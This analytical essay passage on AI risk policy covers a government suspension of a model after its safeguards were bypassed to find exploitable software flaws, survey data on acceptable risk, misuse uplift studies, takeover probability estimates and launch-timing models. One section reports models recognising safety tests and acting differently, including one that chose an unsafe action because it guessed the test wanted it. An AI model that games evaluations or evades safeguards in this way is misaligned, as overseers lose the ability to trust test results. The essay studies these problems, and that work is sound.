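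Officials have said little about their reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter didn't give details of the security concern. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He added that other agencies had not reviewed the decision because the law didn't require it.

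Anthropic, an interested party, gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic also reported that when it repeated the exploit test on other models, all of them succeeded, including much weaker ones. If that is right, the method added almost no marginal risk. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the same discovery as making a cyber weapon operable, and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

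The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his team had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one.

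Outside lawyers disagreed about the legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible but the facts uncertain. When someone abroad sends the model a question, its weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on Anthropic's servers, so it is far from clear that anything has been exported. The Harvard essay is more doubtful and compares access to a model with cloud computing, which regulators had treated as a service outside export controls. Loveless, however, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that these controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to cover.

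Shapira's *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable* welcomes the order as proof that governments can pause AI, although he thinks the government had bad motives and likens the process to a clown show. This is a fair reply to people who think governments can't do so. But the episode shows only that one government could stop one company for less than three weeks, which is far easier than enforcing a worldwide halt.

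The suspension resembled a precautionary measure, since the government acted on a suspicion and left the company to resolve it. But no official explained publicly what evidence would be enough to lift the order, or estimated what users would lose in the meantime, as the European Commission's procedure for precaution would require. The restriction also fitted the danger poorly, because a way around the safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, and the order would have let the American keep access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

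Kessler named the president's June 2 executive order, which asks developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, as the current framework. Participation is voluntary, but Kessler also said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. Developers therefore have a strong reason to satisfy officials, but they don't know what level of risk officials would accept.

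### How much risk people say they would accept

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a University of Queensland survey in which 94 per cent of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The risk of death in commercial aviation is about 1 in 30 million per flight, and about 150 people die each year. Noetel contrasts this with forecasts of a 2 to 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and calculates that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying.

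If flying kills 150 people a year, a risk 4,000 times as high means 600,000 expected deaths a year. Noetel compares this to five full Dreamliners crashing every day, which would kill about as many people. But the aviation figure counts actual deaths, while the 600,000 is an average over a disaster that would probably never happen. The ratio also depends on how many people the catastrophe is assumed to kill. Respondents who want AI to be "as safe as flying" may be thinking of a self-driving car or a medical chatbot, so their answer doesn't amount to choosing a limit on the chance of a catastrophe this century.

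Other questions in the survey come closer to the choice that developers face. In Noetel's paraphrase:

- 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.
- A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

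The last result directly challenges the calculations in favour of haste. In Bostrom's simple model, 20 extra years of life at the same quality justify a risk of universal death of up to 33.3 per cent, even without solving climate change. Half of the Australians refused a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that might not kill everyone. Häggström had guessed that ordinary people would reject even a 1 per cent risk, and about half did, so the survey does not support the idea that everyone shares his view or Bostrom's arithmetic.

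The delay questions are weaker evidence because, at least as Noetel describes them, they mention the benefits of waiting but not the harms. About 620 million people would die during a 10-year delay, based on Bostrom's count of 170,000 deaths a day. Nobody knows how many of them advanced AI could have saved, and it may be very few, but respondents could answer differently if told that it might save some.

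People also find small probabilities hard to judge. A researcher could test for this by asking one group about a 1 per cent risk and another about a 0.1 per cent risk. If both groups gave much the same answers, their answers would reflect a general dislike of catastrophe, and a regulator couldn't use them to decide which of the two risks to set as the limit.

*Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a survey for the Australian campaign group Safe AI Campaign, found opinion more evenly divided on a broader question. In it, 46 per cent of respondents thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The summary calls this "most" in one sentence and "nearly half" in another, but only "nearly half" is accurate. The campaign wants stricter rules, which is a reason to give its figures more weight than its descriptions of them.

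Hundreds of millions of people use AI, which shows that they find it useful but hardly anything about how much catastrophic risk they would accept. Someone who stops using a chatbot gives up all of its benefits but remains exposed to almost exactly the same chance of a disaster. So although a critic might argue that behaviour is better evidence than surveys, Starr's approach of inferring acceptable risk from the dangers people already live with fails for catastrophes.

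Surveys like these can't set a limit, but they are evidence against a developer's claim that the public has tacitly agreed to a risk of several per cent. When the University of Queensland researchers asked whether managing risks or driving innovation should come first, 72 per cent chose managing risks. A government could follow that preference by demanding better evidence from developers, even without knowing exactly how much risk voters would tolerate.

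### Who may accept a risk for everyone

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough", because the risks fall on everyone. They point out that food and drug manufacturers aren't the sole judges of their own products' safety. They want governments, academics and civil society to help choose the thresholds and check whether companies keep to them. They don't consider industry bodies independent, since the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding.

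There are two objections to letting companies decide whether the risk of releasing an AI system is acceptable. The first is that they profit from release and may underestimate the risk, a problem that independent assessors could largely solve. The second is that a company can accept a risk to its own money, and its customers can accept some risks to themselves, but neither can consent for a person who has never used the product. This objection would remain even if the company's estimate were perfect and its motives were pure. An outside audit that confirmed a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe would make the estimate more credible, but it wouldn't give the company permission to impose that risk.

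Companies can reply that they routinely impose risks on strangers without asking for each one's consent, as drivers and power stations do, but drivers and power stations operate under limits set by a public authority. Britain set its limits for nuclear power after a public inquiry, and Koessler and colleagues suggest public consultations for AI thresholds too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no evidence that OpenAI had asked the public what level of risk it would accept, or asked regulators what should count as acceptable.

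Handing the decision to a government doesn't automatically make it legitimate. In the Fable 5 case, officials appointed by elected politicians acted against one company by private letter and barely explained their reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that the officials were targeting Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an obvious interest in saying so after losing access to its own product, but such a process would also protect the public from officials who approve a dangerous model as a favour.

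Even a fair national process gives no vote to people in other countries, who would be most of those killed in a catastrophe. Britain's nuclear regulator mostly didn't face this problem. The Australians in the survey can vote for a government that requires testing before a model is sold in Australia, but they can't vote on whether a company in California trains it.

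## Whether the risks of AI can be estimated well enough

A company or government that decides how much risk is acceptable still has to estimate how much risk there is. Both a fixed limit and a risk-benefit criterion require such an estimate, and critics of these criteria say that nobody has one worth using.

The critics have a stronger case about some risks than about others. Criminals already use AI to break into companies' computer systems, and police forces and security firms have years of figures on break-ins. No AI system has ever seized control of a country, so there are no past cases from which to estimate that risk.

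### Estimating the damage from ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. Each estimate starts with a threat scenario that specifies the attacker, the target and the method. In one scenario, a gang of about ten skilled criminals looks for small and medium-sized firms whose web-facing software has a known flaw, then breaks in, copies their data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

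The next step is a baseline, the damage that such gangs would do without useful help from AI:

- yearly damage = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success
- 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million

The figure of ten gangs comes from several estimates. Murray and colleagues assume that about 200 gangs have the right size and skill. They estimate that 40 per cent of these target firms of this size, that 40 per cent of those both copy and encrypt the data, and that 29 per cent of these get in through a software flaw. Some of these shares come from industry surveys and others are assumptions. The true number of gangs could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40.

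The chance of success is the product of nine probabilities, one for each step that could fail. The gang has a 60 per cent chance of getting in, then a 50 per cent chance of running its programs there, then a 70 per cent chance of gaining an administrator's powers, and so on. Most steps are more likely than not to succeed, but the gang gets through all nine in only 6.4 per cent of attempts. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if every step were a tenth more likely to succeed than the experts thought, the damage would be 2.4 times as high.

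To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues then asked experts how each number would change if the criminals had an AI system that could solve a particular task from a hacking test, such as Cybench. Nobody has data on this, so the estimate depends on judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values for each number, then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. This took so much work that Murray and colleagues did it for only one scenario. They also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and used its answers for all nine scenarios.

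Finally, a computer picks a value for each number from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The results for the ransomware scenario, based on the simulated experts, are:

| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves every task in the tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

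For late-2025 systems, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, and the most likely value is almost the same as the baseline. Nobody knows exactly how many gangs there are or how often they attack, so part of this uncertainty has nothing to do with AI. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The model assumes that criminals can use the AI without restrictions and that their victims don't improve their defences, both of which make the estimate too high. It also doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack, which makes the estimate too low as a measure of the total danger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the numbers are more useful for comparisons, such as finding the step of an attack where AI helps most, and for showing experts where they disagree.

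Ransomware is also one of the easier cases. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but it doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. Very different methods could therefore comply with the Code and produce very different estimates of the same risk.

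### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Experiments can replace some of the expert judgement. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the leading AI models as well, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

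Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to show that AI doesn't help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI dividing a beginner's chance of success by about four or multiplying it by about 2.6.

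Suppose a developer had decided in advance to add strict safeguards to any model that at least doubled a beginner's chance of success. The interval includes 2, so the developer could not decide from this trial whether to add them. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 630 participants, four times as many, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate. Developers would probably have replaced the models before such a trial ended.

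Other results suggest that AI helped a little. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it, and 69 per cent of those with AI grew the cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a doubling.

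The trial would have been informative if the developer had chosen a much higher threshold, such as the fivefold increase from laboratory skill in the earlier invented example. That increase lies well outside both ranges, so the developer could have concluded that the models of mid-2025 didn't help beginners that much with these tasks. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and newer models or more skilled users might do better.

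### How likely people think loss of control is

In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto on the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. Christiano co-invented a training method that helped make ChatGPT possible and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. He thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, according to the transcript published by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He also said that any number was a subjective opinion, because he had no quantitative model and no similar past events to use.

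In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, as Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) recalls. It would be a mistake to conclude that his estimate had more than tripled in two months. The coin flip assumes the fastest possible development, while the September figures come without that condition. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that developers go as fast as possible, with a 50 per cent risk, and that the risk is otherwise about 6 per cent:

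0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.06 = about 15 per cent

That person could give both figures on the same day. A third figure comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano later that month. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary, which gives a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This figure is about what an AI could do, so it isn't an estimate of a takeover either.

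Other people's estimates are much lower. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions) put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups discussed the question for months, and their median estimates still differed by a factor of about eight.

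Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. But before the biology trial, experts and superforecasters expected 12 per cent of the beginners to complete the core sequence without AI and 27 per cent with it. Both figures were too high, and the trial didn't find the large benefit from AI that they expected.

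In these two cases, forecasters underestimated what AI could do in a test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Two cases aren't enough to establish a pattern. They also provide little evidence about estimates of extinction, because someone who correctly forecasts the result of a mathematics competition may still be wrong about whether AI systems will seek power.

### When a model recognises the test

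Developers could try to replace guesses about loss of control with evidence from safety tests, but some models can tell when they are being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9 per cent of the transcripts from one evaluation. The paper also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained models not to scheme against their users. The models took fewer covert actions afterwards, but they also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

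To see how much this could matter, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has harmful goals. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes a set of safety tests, while a harmful one fails them nine times out of ten if it doesn't realise it is being tested.

- If the harmful model never recognises the tests, a pass lowers the chance that the model is harmful from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.
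- If the harmful model recognises the tests four times out of five and then behaves well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent.

In the second case, the developer has learned almost nothing from a perfect result. More tests of the same kind may not help, because the model could pass them all for the same reason.

It is less clear how often models act more safely because they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) gave hazardous tasks to models that control robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, a developer who relied on the tests would underestimate the danger in ordinary use. But obvious danger may have made the model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse.

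Recognising a test doesn't always make a model more careful. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response. It then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different kinds of suspicion affect behaviour differently, so the share of transcripts in which a model mentions a test is a poor guide. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low share is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the tests.

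### Whether a poor number is better than none

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar events in the past, as a car insurer does, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction through AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for advanced AI. The third is personal judgement, but people can't show that they are good at judging the chance of an event that has never happened.

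A good record on other questions doesn't solve this, because checking small probabilities takes a very long record. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated events, another gives 0.1 per cent, and none of the events happens. The probability of this outcome is about 90 per cent if the second forecaster is right, but still 37 per cent if the first is. A hundred questions therefore can't reliably show which forecaster is right, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

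Christiano's remarks support much of this argument, since he also says there is no model and no set of similar events. But he thinks the danger calls for immediate action, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments will use unreliable numbers to justify drastic restrictions.

People who favour estimates reply that developers rely on an estimate even when they refuse to state one. In the invented example, releasing the medical model saves lives on balance only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 500, so a developer who releases it to save lives is acting as if the chance were below that. If the developer writes the number down, other people can challenge it.

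This is a good reason to state the assumptions behind a decision, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. It also applies only to someone who compares expected harms and benefits. A developer who withholds the model because its worst outcome is unacceptable isn't assuming any particular probability. A number can also make a guess look like a measurement, especially after people have repeated it without its conditions, as could easily happen with Christiano's coin flip.

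Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Someone who trusts the estimates more can take a similar approach by first checking whether the decision depends on which estimate is right.

### When a rough estimate is enough

A decision is robust if every credible estimate of the risk falls on the same side of the limit on acceptable risk, even if the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. If the limit lies within the range of estimates, the decision depends on which estimate is right, and better evidence may be worth gathering.

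Cheap safeguards often pass this test. Suppose a filter costs $10 million a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the filter is worth its cost when the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above 2 in a million. A developer who puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 would still be right to install the filter even if the estimate were 500 times too high. Similar reasoning supports basic security, records of what AI agents do, and reports of serious incidents. These measures also help against ordinary crime and accidents.

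Releasing a weak model can also be a robust decision. If the only dangerous things a model can do are things people have been doing with other models for years, every credible estimate of the added risk is low, and the developer doesn't need an elaborate study to release it.

Whether to build superintelligence depends on the limit. Current estimates run from the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to Christiano's coin flip. They don't measure quite the same thing, because the first is the chance of extinction by 2100 and the second is the chance of a takeover if developers hurry. But some of the limits proposed earlier are so far from these estimates that the difference hardly matters:

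| Highest acceptable risk | Where the estimates fall | Is the decision robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Russell: 1 in 100 million a year | All far above the limit | Yes, against building |
| Jones: 4.9% for faster growth alone (γ = 2) | On both sides | No |
| Bostrom's simplest model: about 97% | All below the cut-off | Yes, for building |

Even the superforecasters' estimate, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 5,000 times Russell's limit. Someone who accepts that limit and someone who applies Bostrom's simplest model could therefore agree on any figure in this range and still reach opposite decisions. More research on the probability wouldn't settle their dispute, because they disagree about which risks are acceptable, but it could change the decision of someone who uses Jones's cut-off.

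The result also depends on which estimates count as credible. Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain of extinction, so their estimate is above even Bostrom's cut-off. Some other researchers consider the danger negligible. But Ord and colleagues propose correcting estimates for the chance that the analysis is flawed. With that correction, these researchers' estimates would fall below Russell's limit only if they were almost certain that their reasoning contained no serious mistake. Someone who wants a particular answer can get it by leaving out inconvenient estimates, so it is safer to decide what makes an estimate credible before looking at the numbers.

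For many decisions about releasing a new frontier model, the risks can't be estimated well enough to tell whether they exceed a given limit. The biology trial couldn't show whether AI doubled a beginner's chance of success, and the ransomware estimates would fall on both sides of a limit of $500 million a year. Anthropic's speed-up in research was too close to its threshold to tell whether it had crossed it.

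When credible estimates of a risk fall on both sides of the limit, a developer can sometimes change its plan instead of improving the estimate. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and credible estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. If restricting access to a few monitored customers cuts the risk at least tenfold, the highest estimate falls to 1 in 2,000 or lower, and the restricted release meets the limit on every credible estimate. The developer no longer needs to know which of the original estimates was right, but it does need good evidence that the restriction reduces the risk that much.

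## When caution costs more than it saves

If a plan looks too risky, developers can restrict access or wait for safety research that may lower the risk. But while they wait, people keep dying of diseases that AI might help cure, and humanity remains exposed to wars and pandemics that AI might help prevent. We can use a simple model to estimate when another year of waiting starts to do more harm than good.

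### A stopping rule

Suppose that launching a powerful AI system either succeeds or kills everyone, and that a success removes whatever danger people faced while they waited. Three quantities then determine the best launch date:

- p is the chance that a launch today would fail.
- r is the yearly rate at which safety work lowers p.
- m is the background hazard, the yearly chance of loss while waiting.

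The chance of surviving t years of waiting is e<sup>−mt</sup>, and the chance that the launch then succeeds is 1 − p. The decision-maker wants to maximise the chance of both:

e<sup>−mt</sup> × (1 − p)

A little more waiting lowers the launch risk at a rate of r × p. It also brings a chance m of loss, but this only matters if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m × (1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the cost. The two are equal when

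p = m / (m + r)

If the risk is above this level, it is better to wait, and if it is below, it is better to launch.

Say the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at a rate of 20 per cent a year. (This is a continuous rate, so over a full year the risk falls by about 18 per cent of its value.) The best date then depends on the background hazard:

| Background hazard | Launch when the risk is | Wait | Chance of success, launching at once | Chance of success at the best date |
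|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year (individual deaths) | 4.8% | About 7 years | 80% | 89% |
| 0.1% a year (an illustrative extinction risk) | 0.5% | About 18 years | 80% | 98% |

Slightly under 1 per cent of people die each year, so the first row suits someone who wants to give the average living person the best chance of benefiting from the launch. The second row suits someone who cares only whether humanity survives. Two such people could want to launch 11 years apart even if they agreed on everything about AI.

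The launch date doesn't have to be exactly right. With a background hazard of 1 per cent, launching three years too early or too late lowers the chance of success by only about one percentage point. Waiting is worse than launching at once only if it lasts more than about 22 years. Raising the starting risk from 20 to 40 per cent lengthens the best wait by only three and a half years.

The rate of safety progress matters more. If it is 5 per cent a year instead of 20, the person in the first row should launch after less than four years, at a risk of nearly 17 per cent.

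The model treats a launch as a single event, although companies release AI in many steps. It also assumes that people know all three quantities, that safety research proceeds at the same pace whether or not anyone builds more advanced systems to study, that a successful launch completely ends the background hazard, and that nobody else launches first.

Bostrom cites an earlier timing model of this kind, which Binder published in 2021. Binder's model considers only the risk of extinction. In this model, if the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should launch once the launch risk has dropped to about 1 per cent.

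If the background hazard never falls towards zero, Binder's reasoning implies that humanity should at some point launch the system, however dangerous it is, because it would otherwise die out eventually. This is a weak reason to launch soon. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have an even chance of surviving for almost 700 years, which leaves a long time to find another way to reduce the hazard.

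Binder also shows how better safety techniques could make things worse. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war has a higher background hazard than humanity as a whole. If it estimates its own hazard at 1 per cent a year, it will launch once the risk of doing so falls to about 9 per cent. A new technique that cuts the launch risk from 12 per cent to 8 would therefore lead the government to launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk is about 1 per cent.

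### Bostrom's optimal delays

Bostrom's now-or-never model compared an immediate launch with none at all. His timing model lets people wait, and counts the years they live before the launch as well as after it. The yearly risk of death is again 1 in 40 before the launch (m<sub>0</sub>) and 1 in 1,400 after a successful one (m<sub>1</sub>). On these assumptions, life expectancy is highest if people launch when

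p = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

This is the stopping rule with m<sub>1</sub> subtracted to account for the value of the years people live while they wait. The table shows Bostrom's results for four starting risks, alongside the level below which the formula favours launching at once.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at once below | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
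|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 0.1% | 93% | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | 69% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, the risk is soon low enough that a short wait will do, while very slow improvement makes waiting achieve too little. If the launch risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its value each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by half a percentage point. But 2.5 per cent of people die in that year, and half of them would have benefited from a launch, so about 1.25 per cent of people lose that benefit.

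Slow safety research is a reason to launch sooner only if people can't speed up the research. In Bostrom's model, launching at once with a 50 per cent risk gives a life expectancy of about 700 years. If more money and talent raised the yearly fall in risk from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the best plan would be to wait 9.4 years, and life expectancy would rise to about 910 years. Slow progress is therefore also a reason to spend more on safety, as Jones recommends.

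The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount it at 3 per cent a year, a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 0.1 per cent a year justifies a wait of 142 years instead of none. Everyone now alive would be dead by then, so for them that means never launching. The model allows such a long wait because in it people have the same chance of dying every year, however old they are. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is again the best choice.

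Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. He expects a "safety windfall", a period of rapid early progress on safety, once researchers can study the finished system instead of weaker predecessors. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the following year, 5 per cent for five more years, and 2 per cent after that. The best pause before deployment is about four months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent or more.

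Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should build the system quickly, then pause before deploying it. But in this scenario each pause ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so the pauses are only as reliable as his guess about the schedule. If the finished system can recognise safety tests and behave well during them, researchers may learn less from studying it than he hopes.

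In another version, the developer doesn't know the starting risk and learns about it from tests. The tests are crude. A system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five, and one with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times out of ten. They help anyway, because the developer can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the risk at launch. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, but people are still better off on average. Testing can therefore prevent excessive caution as well as recklessness, if the developer acts on the results.

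These models still permit launching at very high risk. With safety improving by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula supports launching at a risk of almost 19 per cent, while the rule that counts only humanity's survival sets the limit at about 1 per cent. Most of the difference arises because the background hazard for an individual in Bostrom's model is 25 times the illustrative hazard for humanity.

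### How a pause can backfire

The calculations so far include only the effects of waiting, but someone also has to bring about a pause and enforce it. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could go wrong. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have done more good. An exemption for national security could push development into secret military projects. A government might also build strong systems of control to enforce the pause and then use them for other purposes.

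Pausing the training of large models also creates a problem if chips keep improving, because developers will be able to train far more powerful models as soon as the pause ends. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, quotes an estimate that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, developers could buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty years.

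Under the stopping rule, with a background hazard of 1 per cent, a seven-year wait lowers the launch risk from 20 per cent to 4.8 per cent. Waiting would still be better than launching at once unless the sudden jump in computing power roughly tripled the remaining risk, to about 14 per cent. That could happen, but a smaller jump would reduce the benefit of the pause without cancelling it.

PauseAI wants to prevent the jump by also restricting improvements in chips and algorithms. This makes the pause more effective but much broader. PauseAI admits that algorithms are harder to police than hardware, so governments would need more surveillance. That makes Bostrom's worry about a permanent apparatus of control more serious.

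Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead on safety work. This kind of pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban could last much longer, but it would also be the easiest to keep for too long, because no country would be continuing development, so people couldn't see what they were missing.

### A delay in the example

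In the invented example, the medical model would save 1,000 lives a year for two years, but releasing it now carries a 0.1 per cent chance of killing a million people. Six months of safety work would cut this chance to 0.04 per cent, and twelve months would cut it to 0.02 per cent. The model's replacement arrives on the same date whether or not the release is delayed, so each six months of delay means 500 fewer lives saved. The last two columns include a 1 per cent chance that the developer's analysis is flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent.

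| Delay | Lives saved | Expected deaths | Net lives saved | Net, if the chance of a flaw stays at 1% | Net, if it halves every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Six months | 1,500 | 400 | 1,100 | 104 | 602 |
| Twelve months | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | −198 | 551 |

If the analysis is sound, the first six months of delay are worthwhile because they prevent 600 expected deaths and lead to 500 others. The second six months prevent only 200 and lead to another 500, so they are excessive under a risk-benefit criterion. Waiting the full year would result in 300 more expected deaths than waiting six months, and 200 more than not waiting at all.

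Whether a developer that doubts its own analysis should wait longer depends on how it would use the time. If it only keeps improving its safeguards against known dangers, the chance of a flaw in the analysis stays the same, and a year's wait makes the release do more harm than good. If outsiders use the time to look for mistakes, waiting becomes much more valuable. Even then, waiting a second six months loses slightly more lives than it saves, though the difference of 51 lives is far too small to rely on.

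A developer with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 would still be waiting after a year, when the chance of catastrophe is twice that limit even without allowing for flaws. If another six months halved the chance again, the developer could release the model, but the expected net benefit would by then be only 400 lives, 700 fewer than if it had released at the six-month mark. The developer may accept this loss to protect people who never agreed to the risk, but a limit on risk alone sets no point at which the loss from delay becomes too great.

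### Stop, go, or wait and monitor

The example assumes that the developer knows how much each delay will lower the risk. Often it must instead decide whether to wait for evidence that might change its mind. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) studies this choice with signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a warning sign must be to justify acting on it.

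Since 2013, European industry groups have promoted an "innovation principle", under which officials should fully assess how their rules would affect innovation. Some see it as a way to neutralise the precautionary principle. Kaivanto argues that the two are compatible in their weak forms. Weak precaution means not waiting for proof of harm before acting, and the weak innovation principle means counting what people lose when regulators block something harmless. The two conflict only when one side refuses to weigh its own concern against the other's.

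In his model, a regulator observes a test score that tends to be higher for harmful systems than for harmless ones. It stops a system that scores above some cut-off. The right cut-off depends on the ratio

R = (chance harmless × cost of wrongly blocking) / (chance harmful × cost of wrongly allowing)

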